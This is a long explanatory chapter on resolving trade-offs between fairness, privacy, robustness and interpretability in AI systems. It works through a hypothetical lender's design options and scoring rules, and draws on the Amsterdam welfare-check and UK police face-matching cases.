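A lender that finds two characteristics in conflict may not have to choose between them. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019), in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, distinguish strict trade-offs, where gaining more of one value always means giving up some of another, from conflicts that exist only because of present technology or social arrangements. They also allow that some conflicts are merely apparent. Conflicts that stem from present constraints are worth dividing further, into those caused by a lack of good methods and those caused by a lack of money or time, because the remedies differ.

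### Four kinds of trade-off

| Kind | Example at the lender | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Logical impossibility | An imperfect model cannot have equal precision and equal error rates for two groups with different default rates | Is there a proof, and do its assumptions hold for this system? |
| Limit of current methods | Training the model to resist manipulated applications lowers its accuracy on honest ones | Does the loss shrink with a different method? |
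| Competition for money or time | This year the data team can either obtain credit histories from abroad or secure the database | Would a larger budget or a later deadline allow both? |
| Artefact of measurement | Correcting the default label seems to lower accuracy | Does the loss remain when the assessor measures it with better data? |

A proof that a trade-off is unavoidable applies only where its assumptions hold. For example, the theorem on robustness and accuracy would not apply to the lender's system if the lender verified most of the weak features with employers and banks, because an attacker could no longer reverse all of them.

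If a new training method reduces the loss from a trade-off, the old method caused part of that loss. If ten methods all fail to reduce it, the result is inconclusive, because the conflict may be unavoidable or nobody may have found the right method yet.

Conflicts over money and time are the easiest to identify, since the lender can ask what it would cost to do both jobs. They are also easy to disguise, because a manager could describe a spending decision as a technical limit. Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) note in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* that an organisation may favour one characteristic simply because another is difficult or expensive to implement. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* gives the example of developers who work as fast as possible and so may not have enough time to make a system safe and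 reliable.

A single trade-off can also be of several kinds at once. Differential privacy limits how much a model can learn about a small group from a fixed number of records. More records would let it learn more, but collecting them takes money and time.

### Three designs and the Pareto frontier

One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every characteristic and better on at least one. The designs that no available design dominates form the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The lender could compare three designs, using the approval rates from the earlier replacement test and, as a crude measure of privacy, the number of personal data fields it holds on each applicant:

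| Design | Creditworthy immigrants approved | Fields held per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| A: original system | 60% | 40 |
| B: label corrected, ten unused fields deleted | 62% | 30 |
| C: same as B, plus credit histories from abroad | 80% | 36 |

Design A is worse than B and C on both fairness and privacy, so a lender still using it can improve both by switching to either. Designs B and C are on the frontier. Moving from B to C raises the approval rate by 18 points but adds six fields, and the lender has to decide whether the increase justifies the extra fields.

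The frontier covers only the designs somebody has thought of. If a foreign credit bureau could send one summary figure instead of six fields, and approvals stayed at 80%, the lender would hold 31 fields and the new design would dominate design C. The frontier also depends on which criteria the lender includes. If the lender includes the cost of making changes, design A is back on the frontier, because leaving a system alone costs nothing this year.

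This may partly explain why studies disagree about trade-offs. Researchers who start with a badly built system will often find that fairness and accuracy rise together, while those who start with a well-tuned one are more likely to find a conflict.

### Conflicting demands for stability

Binkyte and colleagues, in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, offer a general account of why conflicts arise. They describe each characteristic as a requirement that something about a model stay stable ("invariant") when something else changes:

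| Characteristic | What changes | What should stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | A protected attribute, such as age or sex | The model's decisions |
| Privacy | One person's record enters or leaves the training data | The result of training, approximately |
| Robustness | The setting, such as the population or the way staff take measurements | The model's performance |
| Explainability | An irrelevant detail of the input | The prediction, which should still respond predictably to relevant details |

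A model can become more accurate on existing data by using any correlation that helps predict the outcome, including correlations it would have to ignore to satisfy another trustworthiness characteristic.

Suppose applicants who fill in a lender's loan form in a foreign language have defaulted slightly more often. A model that uses the applicant's choice of language as an input will be more accurate on the lender's records. It will also treat immigrants worse, and it may fail when the lender opens branches in a region with different immigrants. Removing this input would therefore make the model fairer and more robust, but somewhat less accurate.

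The account also fits the finding that noise added to protect privacy can harm small groups. To predict well for a small group such as recent immigrants, the model has to learn from the few records it has of them, but privacy requires that no single record affect the model much.

Binkyte and colleagues argue that statistical methods may be enough to meet one requirement on a fixed dataset. To meet several at once, a designer has to know which correlations come from stable causes and which are accidental, and usually cannot learn this from data alone.

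### Blocking some causal paths and leaving others

A causal graph is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from college admissions. In its graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both an applicant's preparation and their entrance test score. An admissions committee might accept race's influence through preparation but reject its influence on test scores through access to coaching. It would then require that an applicant's chance of admission stay the same if their race were changed along the coaching path alone.

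At the lender, migration status might affect the estimate along two paths. Recent immigrants have blank credit histories, which tell the lender nothing about whether they will repay. They have also spent less time in their current jobs, which may genuinely make their income less secure. Take an applicant whose estimate is 17% without either influence, plus nine points for the blank history and four for short employment:

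| Paths blocked | Estimate | Decision at the 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Refuse |
| Blank history only | 21% | Refuse |
| Both | 17% | Approve |

A rule that removed every influence of migration status would approve this applicant. If short employment does raise the risk, the lender would make a loan with a 21% chance of default while believing the chance was 17%. Selective blocking avoids that error, but the applicant gets no loan.

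In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) developed a way to calculate how much accuracy a model loses when each path is blocked. They train versions of the model with different paths blocked, then measure how much the prediction error rises and how much the gap between groups shrinks. They average the results over every order of blocking, as in the Shapley calculation for the lender's two repairs.

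Plečko and Bareinboim's main example uses US census data from 2018 to predict salaries. Blocking the influence of sex never reduced the error, whichever path they blocked. Blocking the indirect paths, which run through education, work and family status, added the most error. Blocking the direct path reduced the gap between the sexes the most for each unit of added error. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are "almost always in tension" from a causal viewpoint. A causal graph therefore allows a designer to give up accuracy only for blocking the paths that people object to, but it does not remove the trade-off.

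### A simulation with five methods

Binkyte and colleagues go further and argue that causal knowledge can improve several characteristics at once without reducing accuracy. They illustrate this with a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They simulate 6,000 patients at three hospitals, train on 70% of the records, test on the rest, and repeat the experiment five times.

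In the simulated world, a patient's age group affects a laboratory measurement and the type of insurance, and all three affect readmission. The researchers treat the path through the laboratory measurement as legitimate, and the path through insurance and the direct effect of age as unfair. Each hospital also has its own readmission pattern and leaves a different artefact on its medical images, which has no effect on readmission. They compared five methods:

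| Method | What it does | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Uses age group, laboratory measurement, image artefact and insurance | Competitive accuracy, but the worst fairness, robustness and privacy |
| Privacy noise | Adds noise to all four fields | A substantial loss of accuracy, and an attacker can still infer some patients' insurance |
| Fairness penalty | Drops age group and penalises differences in average predictions between age groups | Strong fairness, but a notable loss of accuracy and more reliance on the artefact |
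| Partial causal knowledge | Trains on varied simulated hospitals and on copies of records with the insurance type redrawn | Best robustness |
| Full causal graph | Uses only the laboratory measurement and the hospital | Best accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

The fairness penalty shows the drawback of blocking paths indiscriminately. It weakened age's influence through both insurance and the laboratory measurement because it could not separate the two.

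The full graph's four first places are less impressive than they seem. Explainability here means the share of the variation in predictions that comes from the laboratory measurement and the hospital, so a model that uses only those two inputs must score 100%, as Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge. They measure fairness by switching a patient's insurance type and measuring how much the prediction changes, so a model that never receives the insurance type must also get a perfect score. Privacy means hiding the insurance type, so privacy and fairness are easy to improve together.

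The accuracy result has a different weakness, which is that only the full-graph model received the hospital as a field, while the others had to infer it from the image artefact. Insurance affects readmission in the simulation, so a model with all the fields, including the hospital, would probably have predicted at least as well as the full-graph model. Binkyte and colleagues reply that designers learn from the graph that they should include the hospital. That is a fair point about good practice, but it does not show that insurance can be left out without reducing accuracy.

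### Objections to the causal remedy

The remedy depends on a correct graph. If the lender draws an arrow from short employment to default where none exists, its model will go on penalising immigrants for something harmless, and the graph will seem to justify the penalty. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but reply that part of a graph is sometimes enough and that language models can help to draw one. Developers can also do without a graph by training on data from varied settings, as in the method that performed best on robustness. But Binkyte and colleagues also concede that a misleading correlation will look stable if it appears in every setting. For example, if every lender in the country has blank histories for immigrants, pooling their data will not expose the problem.

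Even with a correct graph, people may disagree about which paths are acceptable. One manager might think short employment is a fair reason for caution, while another might object that recent immigrants could not have worked in the country for longer. The Nuffield Foundation observes that such disputes can reflect different views of justice. For example, some people care most about free choice and others about how outcomes are distributed. The Foundation adds that settling these disputes often takes a political process. Binkyte and colleagues agree that causal methods cannot end them, but argue that a graph makes the choice explicit, where an engineer might otherwise have made it without telling anyone.

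Blocking a path can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that when an admissions policy satisfies the common causal definitions of fairness, some other policy would almost always produce both more graduates and a more diverse class. Under one prominent definition, the college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. The proof matters to people who judge a policy by its results. Someone who thinks it wrong for coaching to affect admission might accept worse results. But a lender that wants to help immigrants should check how many get affordable loans before and after it blocks a path.

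Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation cannot show what would happen in deployed systems, because it used only one linear model of the world with one set of values. They offer it as an illustration, cite separate work in which causal models needed less privacy noise, and call for shared datasets on which others can test the idea.

Evidence from real data is less favourable so far. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) compared models that used every available field with models that used only causal ones. The models with every field were more accurate both in the original setting and in new ones, where causal models are supposed to have the advantage. According to the study, this is because real tabular data do not meet the theory's assumptions, and supporters of causal methods still need to find real datasets where those methods work. For now, the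 stability account is more convincing as an explanation of conflicts than as a way to remove them.

### Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, denies a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), Rudin and co-authors hold that in many high-stakes applications, models that people can directly follow perform at least as well as "black boxes", whose workings people cannot follow.

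An interpretable model may be more accurate in practice than a more complex one, because simpler models are often easier to fit well. One argument for a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is that interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best of them cannot beat the best model overall. This is true of ideal models, but a developer with a few thousand loan records will not find the ideal model of either type.

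Recent experiments support both sides:

- *XNNTab* (2025) introduced an interpretable neural network for tables of data. It matched black boxes on most of the datasets tested and fell slightly behind on some.
- *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found a black box more accurate than an additive model, which gives each field its own curve and adds up the results. Given one positive and one negative case, the black box ranked them correctly 91.7% of the time and the additive model 90.0%.
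- *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models compete well on tables, especially small ones, but lose accuracy where the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many fields.

The last point suggests when to expect a trade-off. If high debt is risky mainly for applicants who also have short employment and irregular income, adding up separate scores for the three fields will miss some of the risk. In photographs, almost everything depends on combinations of pixels, since a single pixel means very little. Rudin's position is therefore much stronger for loan records than for medical images.

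Some of the disagreement is about measurement. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers have no objective measure of interpretability. A network that performs as well as a black box may be interpretable to its designers but not to a loan applicant.

A lender could instead keep the black box and explain its decisions with a separate program. The 2026 comparison supports this option. A predictor built only from the explanations was nearly as accurate as the black box, so the explanations had captured most of what the model did. But the explanation program can also fail. During development, the researchers found that an easily made coding mistake reversed the direction of every explanation from one widely used method. If the lender made the same mistake, it would tell applicants that a higher income had counted against them. An interpretable model cannot fail in this way because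 it needs no separate explanation program.

Interpretability can also increase training time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models took much longer to train. For a lender that retrains once a year, a few extra hours would hardly matter. It could train both types of model on its own records, and if the additive model were only a point or two less accurate, the remaining question would be how much that difference harms applicants.

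### Costs measured against biased labels

A fairness repair can appear to lower accuracy when the test data contain the same bias as the training data. Suppose the lender tests two models on 1,000 immigrants who borrowed in the past. Of these, 900 repaid in full and 100 did not, but the faulty label also marks 200 of the 900 as defaulters because they paid late.

| People the model would refuse | Old model | Repaired model |
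|---|---|---|
| Did not repay (100) | 80 | 80 |
| Repaid late (200) | 150 | 30 |
| Repaid on time (700) | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy against the faulty label | 91% | 79% |
| Accuracy against actual repayment | 81% | 93% |

The repaired model wrongly refuses 120 fewer people and catches just as many defaulters. A lender that tested against the faulty label would record this improvement as a 12-point loss.

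*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes research that also found, more generally, that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is a false notion when the test data are as biased as the training data. When the researchers simulated fair labels for the test data, fairness and accuracy rose together. The trade-off in the census example may be partly of this kind. If employers underpaid some women in 2018, a model that ignores sex will predict those salaries less accurately, but the added error matters only to someone who wants to reproduce the underpayment.

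However, simulated labels reflect the researchers' assumptions about what a fair world looks like. They can show what follows if labels are biased, but not whether the labels in a particular dataset are biased. Without independent evidence, anyone could dismiss an unwelcome loss of accuracy by calling the data unfair. The lender can get such evidence by checking bank records for a sample of 200 accounts marked as defaults to see who eventually repaid.

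If the corrected labels still showed that immigrants defaulted more often, perhaps because they lost their jobs more often in a recession, the two measures of fairness would still conflict. The lender would then know how much of the trade-off was real.

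## Deciding trade-offs inside a risk assessment

Better labels, methods and budgets can remove some conflicts between trustworthiness characteristics. For the rest, the lender has to choose among designs that each make at least one characteristic worse. Assessors usually face this choice in a risk register, which lists a system's known risks with a score and an owner for each. A mitigation that lowers one score can raise another, so the assessor has to rescore the whole register for each design.

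### Three options for detecting bias

The lender cannot routinely check how its system treats recent immigrants unless it knows which applicants are recent immigrants. It has three options:

- Option A: hold no data on migration status.
- Option B: ask every applicant and store the answers.
- Option C: ask every applicant, but add privacy noise by switching a random quarter of the answers before storing them.

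Option C still lets the lender measure a gap. Suppose equal numbers of residents and immigrants apply, and the lender approves 80% of the residents and 60% of the immigrants. A quarter of each recorded group really belongs to the other, so the recorded approval rates are 75% for residents and 65% for immigrants. The lender knows how many answers it switched, so it can double this ten-point gap to recover the true one. Doubling the gap also doubles the random error, so the lender needs about four times as many applicants for the same certainty. In return, someone who stole the file could not be sure of anyone's status.

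The lender's team scores two failure modes for each option, multiplying severity, occurrence and detection as in any FMEA:

| Option | Undetected bias | Leak of sensitive data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no group data | 7 × 5 × 9 = 315 | 8 × 1 × 4 = 32 | 347 |
| B: group data | 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 | 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 | 201 |
| C: group data with noise | 7 × 5 × 5 = 175 | 8 × 1 × 4 = 32 | 207 |

Option B cuts the bias score by two thirds but triples the score for leaks, so the sum falls by only 42%. A team that rescored only the bias row would overstate the reduction in risk. Other rows may change too. For example, a question about migration status could discourage some immigrants from applying.

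Option C is better than A on bias and equal on leaks, so the choice is between B and C. B's sum is six points lower than C's, which favours B. A rule against any failure with a severity of 8 or more and an occurrence of 3 or more would exclude B and leave C. The ranking by sum is also sensitive to small changes in scoring. If the team judged leaks under B slightly harder to notice and raised their detection score from 4 to 5, the leak row would be 120 and B's sum would be 225, higher than C's.

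### The exchange rate hidden in a sum

Moving from option C to option B lowers the bias score by 70 points and raises the leak score by 64. By adding the scores, the lender treats a point of bias and a point of leakage as equally bad, so it prefers B. If it considered a point of leakage 10% worse than a point of bias, the 64 points would count as 70.4 and the lender would choose C.

The same calculation works with weights. If bias has weight *w* and leaks have weight 1 − *w*, option B has the lower score when

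105*w* + 96(1 − *w*) < 175*w* + 32(1 − *w*)

This simplifies to *w* > 64/134, or about 48%. The plain sum gives bias a weight of 50%, just above that threshold, although nobody at the lender chose that weight. Vyhmeister and Castane similarly fix how much each characteristic counts against the others when they add scores for robustness, transparency and safety in TAI-PRM.

The team also compares the characteristics when it assigns severity scores. If it gives a leak an 8 and undetected bias a 7, it has judged that a leak is worse. Kersing (2026), in a doctoral thesis on data-driven welfare, argues that claims of objectivity hide the political and normative choices in a technology's design. The lender's calculation is a small example, because a manager who saw only "201 against 207" would not know that the result depended on a judgment about how much privacy matters.

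Piorkowski, Hind and Richards (2022), in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments*, recommend that a summary score show how each measure contributed to it and reflect the setting where people use the system. They also warn that caveats tend to disappear when people pass scores on. News reports, for instance, often describe a candidate as winning even when the lead is within the poll's margin of error. The same caution applies to the lender's six-point difference.

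### Five rules for combining scores

The table shows five rules applied to the same register. In the last column, the detection score for leaks under option B is 5 instead of 4.

| Rule | Original scores | Leaks under B harder to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | B (201 against 207) | C (207 against 225) |
| Pairwise weighting, with bias three times as important as leaks | B (103 against 139) | B (109 against 139) |
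| Threshold: no failure with severity 8 or more and occurrence 3 or more | C | C |
| Weakest characteristic | B (worst score 105 against 175) | B (120 against 175) |
| Sampled preferences, with no prior view | B (52% of samples) | C (56% of samples) |

Someone who wanted option B or option C could find a rule to support it, so the lender should choose its rule before it sees the scores.

**Weighted sums.** The plain sum is a weighted sum with equal weights. Weighted sums work well when people agree on the weights and a gain on one characteristic can make up for a loss on another. A lender could reasonably use one to weigh slightly slower decisions against slightly clearer explanations. They are much less suitable when a good average could hide an unacceptable result.

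A weighted sum can also exclude a sensible compromise. Suppose an outside firm offers to store the answers and give the lender limited access. This option, D, scores 7 × 5 × 4 = 140 for bias and 8 × 2 × 5 = 80 for leaks. It has a lower leak score than B and a lower bias score than C, so neither dominates it. But no choice of weights gives D the lowest weighted sum. D comes closest at the tipping point of 48%, where it scores 109 and B and C tie at about 100.

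**Pairwise comparison.** Many people find it easier to compare two characteristics than to assign percentages to seven. The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed, turns such comparisons into weights. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a scale in which 1 means equal importance, 3 a slight preference and 5 a clear preference. The team enters its answers in a matrix *A*, where *a*ᵢⱼ is the ratio of characteristic *i*'s importance to characteristic *j*'s. The weights *w* solve the equation *A**w* = *λ**w*, where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue of *A*. The team then scales the weights to add up to 1.

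If the lender considers fairness and privacy equally important and each three times as important as cost, the weights are 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7. If it instead preferred fairness to privacy, privacy to cost and cost to fairness, each by a factor of three, its preferences would be circular and every weight would be one third. A consistency ratio detects such contradictions. *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns* (2026) gives the usual limit as 0.1, and the ratio for these circular preferences is more than ten times that.

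The consistency check does not detect disagreement between people. When several experts take part, the method combines their answers with a geometric mean, as *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) explains. If one manager considers fairness three times as important as privacy and another thinks the reverse, the mean is √(3 × 1/3) = 1. The lender would then use equal weights, which neither manager supports, and choose option B by a narrow margin.

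Consistency also doesn't show that anyone holds the preferences. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) describes prompting a language model to simulate a panel of experts, compare ten criteria and check that the consistency ratio is below 0.1. This could produce a useful first draft of the weights, but a lender that relied on it would be balancing its applicants' interests according to the preferences of simulated experts.

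A minimum threshold suits harms that no benefit elsewhere could justify, and legal limits that the lender has no right to trade away. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) proposes one for language models in finance. It scores a model from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions. For high-stakes regulated work, it recommends a weighted average of at least 4, with no dimension below 3. A model with six scores of 5 and one of 1 has an equal-weight average of 4.4 but fails because of the score of 1.

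Deciding where to put the limit is difficult. The lender's rule excludes option B because a leak has a severity of 8. If the limit were 7, the rule would exclude all three options, since undetected bias has a severity of 7 and an occurrence of 5 in each of them. Because of this one-point difference in severity, the rule protects applicants from leaks but not from bias. The rule also gives anyone who prefers option B a reason to score the occurrence of leaks as 2 instead of 3.

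The lender can also rank each option by its worst score. This makes sense when one weak point can ruin everything else, as when an attacker needs only one way into a system. But the rule ignores the other scores. The lender would choose an option with scores of 98 for bias and 96 for leaks over one with 105 and 32, accepting 64 more points of leakage to remove seven points of bias. The rule may also fail to protect the worst-off people, who may suffer most from problems with a characteristic that has a good average score.

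### Sampling preferences

People who cannot agree on weights can try many of them. In Steinle's preference sampling, a computer draws thousands of random sets of weights and finds the best option for each. An option's score is the share of sets for which it is best. The user can make the draw favour one characteristic, strongly or slightly depending on how sure they are.

With only two characteristics, the lender can calculate the shares directly. Option B wins whenever the weight on bias exceeds 48%, option C wins below that, and A never wins. If every weight from 0 to 100% is equally likely, B's share is 52% and C's is 48%. These shares show far more clearly than the sums how close the decision is. Steinle suggests parameters such as 5 and 3 for someone who is moderately confident that one characteristic matters more. If the lender applied them in favour of fairness, B's share would rise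 to 81%, or to 67% if leaks were harder to detect.

The shares also depend on which options are compared. If two suppliers offered option B on identical terms, they would split its 52%, and option C would lead with 48% even though it had not improved. Steinle acknowledges this dependence and suggests studying it with voting theory.

Another weakness of the method is that it can favour specialists over good all-round models. Among 21 older language models, Ernie had the second-highest average score, 75%, but received 0% of the votes because other models beat it under every set of weights. The model oasst-12b was only 17th by average, at 41%, yet received 10% of the votes because it had the highest fairness score and won when fairness had a large enough weight. Steinle sampled preferences within each characteristic as well as between them, which probably strengthened this effect.

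Steinle presents preference sampling as stricter than the Pareto frontier, which never removed more than 48% of the models. Of the 11 models on one frontier, only five won any of 100 million samples. Steinle concludes that the other six should not count as trustworthy, but expects that every model on the frontier would eventually win, given enough samples. Option D is a counterexample, since no number of samples would select it. A model that never wins may be a poor choice or a compromise that weighted sums cannot select.

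A sensible procedure is for the lender to set thresholds for the few harms it will not trade off, rule out options that fail them, and compare the rest using weighted scores. It should also report how much a score or weight would have to change to reverse the result. If a small change would do so, the lender needs better evidence or an argument about values.

### Giving reasons for a trade-off

Sanderson and colleagues, in their 2024 review, compare five approaches to ethical trade-offs. Scoring is only one of them:

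| Approach | What the lender would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant characteristic | Put privacy first and accept whatever happens to fairness | Leaves no room for balance |
| Risk reduction | Accept some loss of privacy to reduce bias, then add safeguards | The safeguards may be inadequate, and the analysis comes late in the design |
| Requirements analysis | Chart how each possible model and type of data affects each characteristic before building anything | The charts become complicated |
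| Quantitative ranking | Score the options and weight the scores | Some values are hard to express as numbers |
| Principlism | Justify the choice under six conditions | Different teams can reach different answers |

The review illustrates requirements analysis with a bank that identifies customers by voice. Adding face images would raise accuracy by 10% but require more personal data. A chart shows the designers this trade-off while the design is still easy to change.

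Principlism, a method from medical ethics, starts from general principles, such as respecting people's autonomy and avoiding harm, and makes them more specific for each case. When the principles still conflict, any balance between them has to meet six conditions. The table applies these conditions to a lender that wants to choose option B over option C, giving up some privacy for fairness.

| Condition | What the lender would have to show |
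|---|---|
| The favoured characteristic has the stronger justification | Undetected bias matters more here than the added risk of a leak |
| The trade-off has a realistic chance of achieving its purpose | The lender will repair any bias it finds |
| No morally preferable alternative exists | Option C would miss bias that option B would find |
| The infringement is as small as possible | The lender asks only for migration status and stores it only as long as necessary |
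| The lender minimises the negative effects | Few staff have access, and applicants hear quickly about any leak |
| The lender treats those affected impartially | It does not discount the privacy of immigrants because they also stand to benefit |

The third condition is the hardest for option B to meet, because option C achieves two thirds of the reduction in the bias score without raising the leak score. But if only 200 people in each group applied, the margin of error on the approval gap would be about 8 points under B and 17 under C. The lender could easily miss a true gap of 10 points under C, which would be a good argument for B. That argument would be much weaker with several thousand applicants in each group.

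The second condition shows that the register leaves out whether anyone acts on what the lender detects. Collecting group data improves the detection score, but it benefits applicants only if somebody acts on the findings.

Developers still have to decide what counts as a strong justification. According to Sanderson and colleagues, one team might maximise the total benefit and another the benefit to the worst-off. At the lender, the worst-off could be immigrants who cannot get loans or those whose status becomes public, so two teams that both prioritise the worst-off might disagree. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that no single approach suits every organisation. They recommend identifying conflicts at the start of a design, using one or more of the approaches to set priorities, and documenting the reasons.

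### Who decides, and whom they ask

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, tells organisations in its guidance *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?* not to leave trade-off decisions to data scientists or engineers, because senior managers are also accountable for them. It recommends clear criteria, an independent approval process and regular reviews. It also expects buyers to evaluate the trade-offs in a supplier's system and, if they cannot tell whether it would comply with the law, to choose another. The ICO's audit toolkit *Data protection by design* adds that someone of appropriate seniority should sign off the decision.

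If the lender's credit manager has targets that depend on the number of loans approved, they should not decide the trade-off alone. A senior manager could make the decision and a separate risk team could approve it. One reason to involve applicants and past borrowers as well is that they, unlike the senior manager and the risk team, bear the consequences of a refusal or a leak.

When organisations assess the risks to people whose data they process, the ICO expects them to seek the views of those people or their representatives, unless there is a good reason not to. It explains that calculations cannot replace those views because a method such as differential privacy may measure how likely someone is to be identified, but not how sensitive that identification would be. A recent immigrant with an uncertain legal status might fear a leak far more than a lender's staff would guess.

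Evidence from welfare supports asking the people affected directly. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when rewarded for judging recipients' views accurately. The study concerned trust, not the weight people give to fairness or privacy, but it gives managers reason to doubt that they can speak for applicants.

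### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam made one of the best-documented decisions of this kind when it developed Slimme Check ("smart check"), a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city stopped the project in November 2023. In June 2025, Guo and Geiger (2025) brought the detailed trade-offs to a wider public in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* and asked whether such programmes could ever be fair.

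Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of the city's first model under several definitions of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly selected, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly selected, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
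| Wrongly selected, as a share of those the model selected | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures and to Dutch applicants on the third. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Investigators could demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. The city considered the third measure too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

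Engineers then reweighted past cases in the training data to correct the nationality bias. Most of that gap closed, but the gap on the third measure grew, as did the one between full-time parents and other applicants. A risk register that scored only nationality bias at this stage would have recorded a success. In a live pilot in 2023, the nationality bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly selected Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly select women than men.

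Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, describes a participation council of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. The council heard a detailed presentation in late 2021 and advised the city in March 2022 to stop developing the system. It objected to using age as a sign of risk and considered the use of personal data disproportionate to the few irregularities the city would find. The developers removed some variables and continued. This partly addressed the first objection but not the second, which was about whether the city should build the system at all.

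In November 2023, an outside researcher also advised stopping the pilot because its benefits did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The responsible alderman, an elected member of the city's executive, ended the project that month because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. Affected people influenced the design and voiced concerns that later proved important, but they had no power to stop the pilot.

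### A police threshold raised and lowered

UK police use a face-matching system to compare pictures of suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the confidence threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision a month after making it.

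The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, the higher threshold would reduce the number of searches with possible matches from about 14,000 to 3,500. But neither number shows how many matches were correct, and some of the lost leads would have pointed to innocent people. To judge the trade-off, the police chiefs needed to know how many correct matches the higher threshold lost and how many wrong ones it prevented in each group. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a wrong match.

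The Home Office's summary, published in December 2025, describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances". The response it lists consists of a new algorithm, reissued training and guidance, updated equality assessments and a planned inspection. It does not mention that the police had raised the threshold and lowered it again. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney expressed disappointment that the regulator had not heard of the bias earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

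POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites 2025 Home Office research in which 64% of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. This support does not settle the choice of threshold, because people can support the technology's use in general and still object to a setting that produces more wrong matches for Black women.

### A record that outsiders can contest

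Outsiders could challenge both cases because they obtained more than the official summaries. Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, names several impact assessments and links to one of them. But under "Considerations", it lists three advantages of the model and no drawbacks. It omits the chosen measure of fairness, the participation council's advice and the pilot's results.

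In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) propose recording such choices in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to reasons and evidence. They contrast this with COMPAS, whose maker never published its reasons for choosing one measure of fairness over another. With an assurance case, a critic can identify the exact step they reject. For example, they might accept that the lender needs group data but dispute the evidence that noisy data would not be enough.

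The ICO's guidance asks for documentation to "an auditable standard", including the reasons for rejecting technical alternatives and the criteria behind the final decision. For the lender, a useful record would contain the following:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Options | A, B, C and D, with the reasons for rejecting three of them |
| Scores | The evidence for each score and a range where experts differ, such as 4 to 5 for detecting leaks under option B |
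| Rule | The method of combining scores, who chose it and when |
| Tipping points | B beats C if bias has a weight above 48%, or above 56% if leaks are harder to detect |
| Objections | What applicants and past borrowers said, and how the lender replied |
| Decision | Who made it, who approved it and what risk remains |
| Review | A fixed date, and events that reopen the decision, such as a leak |

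The lender could keep a technical version for auditors and publish a plainer one without details that would help an attacker. An applicant who thought privacy deserved 60% of the weight could then see that the lender's own scores supported option C at that weight.

Outsiders also need a way to check the figures. Data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving journalists individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own data, and the city returned only totals. The journalists had to trust those results, and the city could not exactly reproduce its earlier split of the data into training and test sets. The lender could keep its split reproducible by saving it, along with the code and settings, when it makes its decision. Even if it had to delete the group data after correcting a bias, it could keep the totals for each group.
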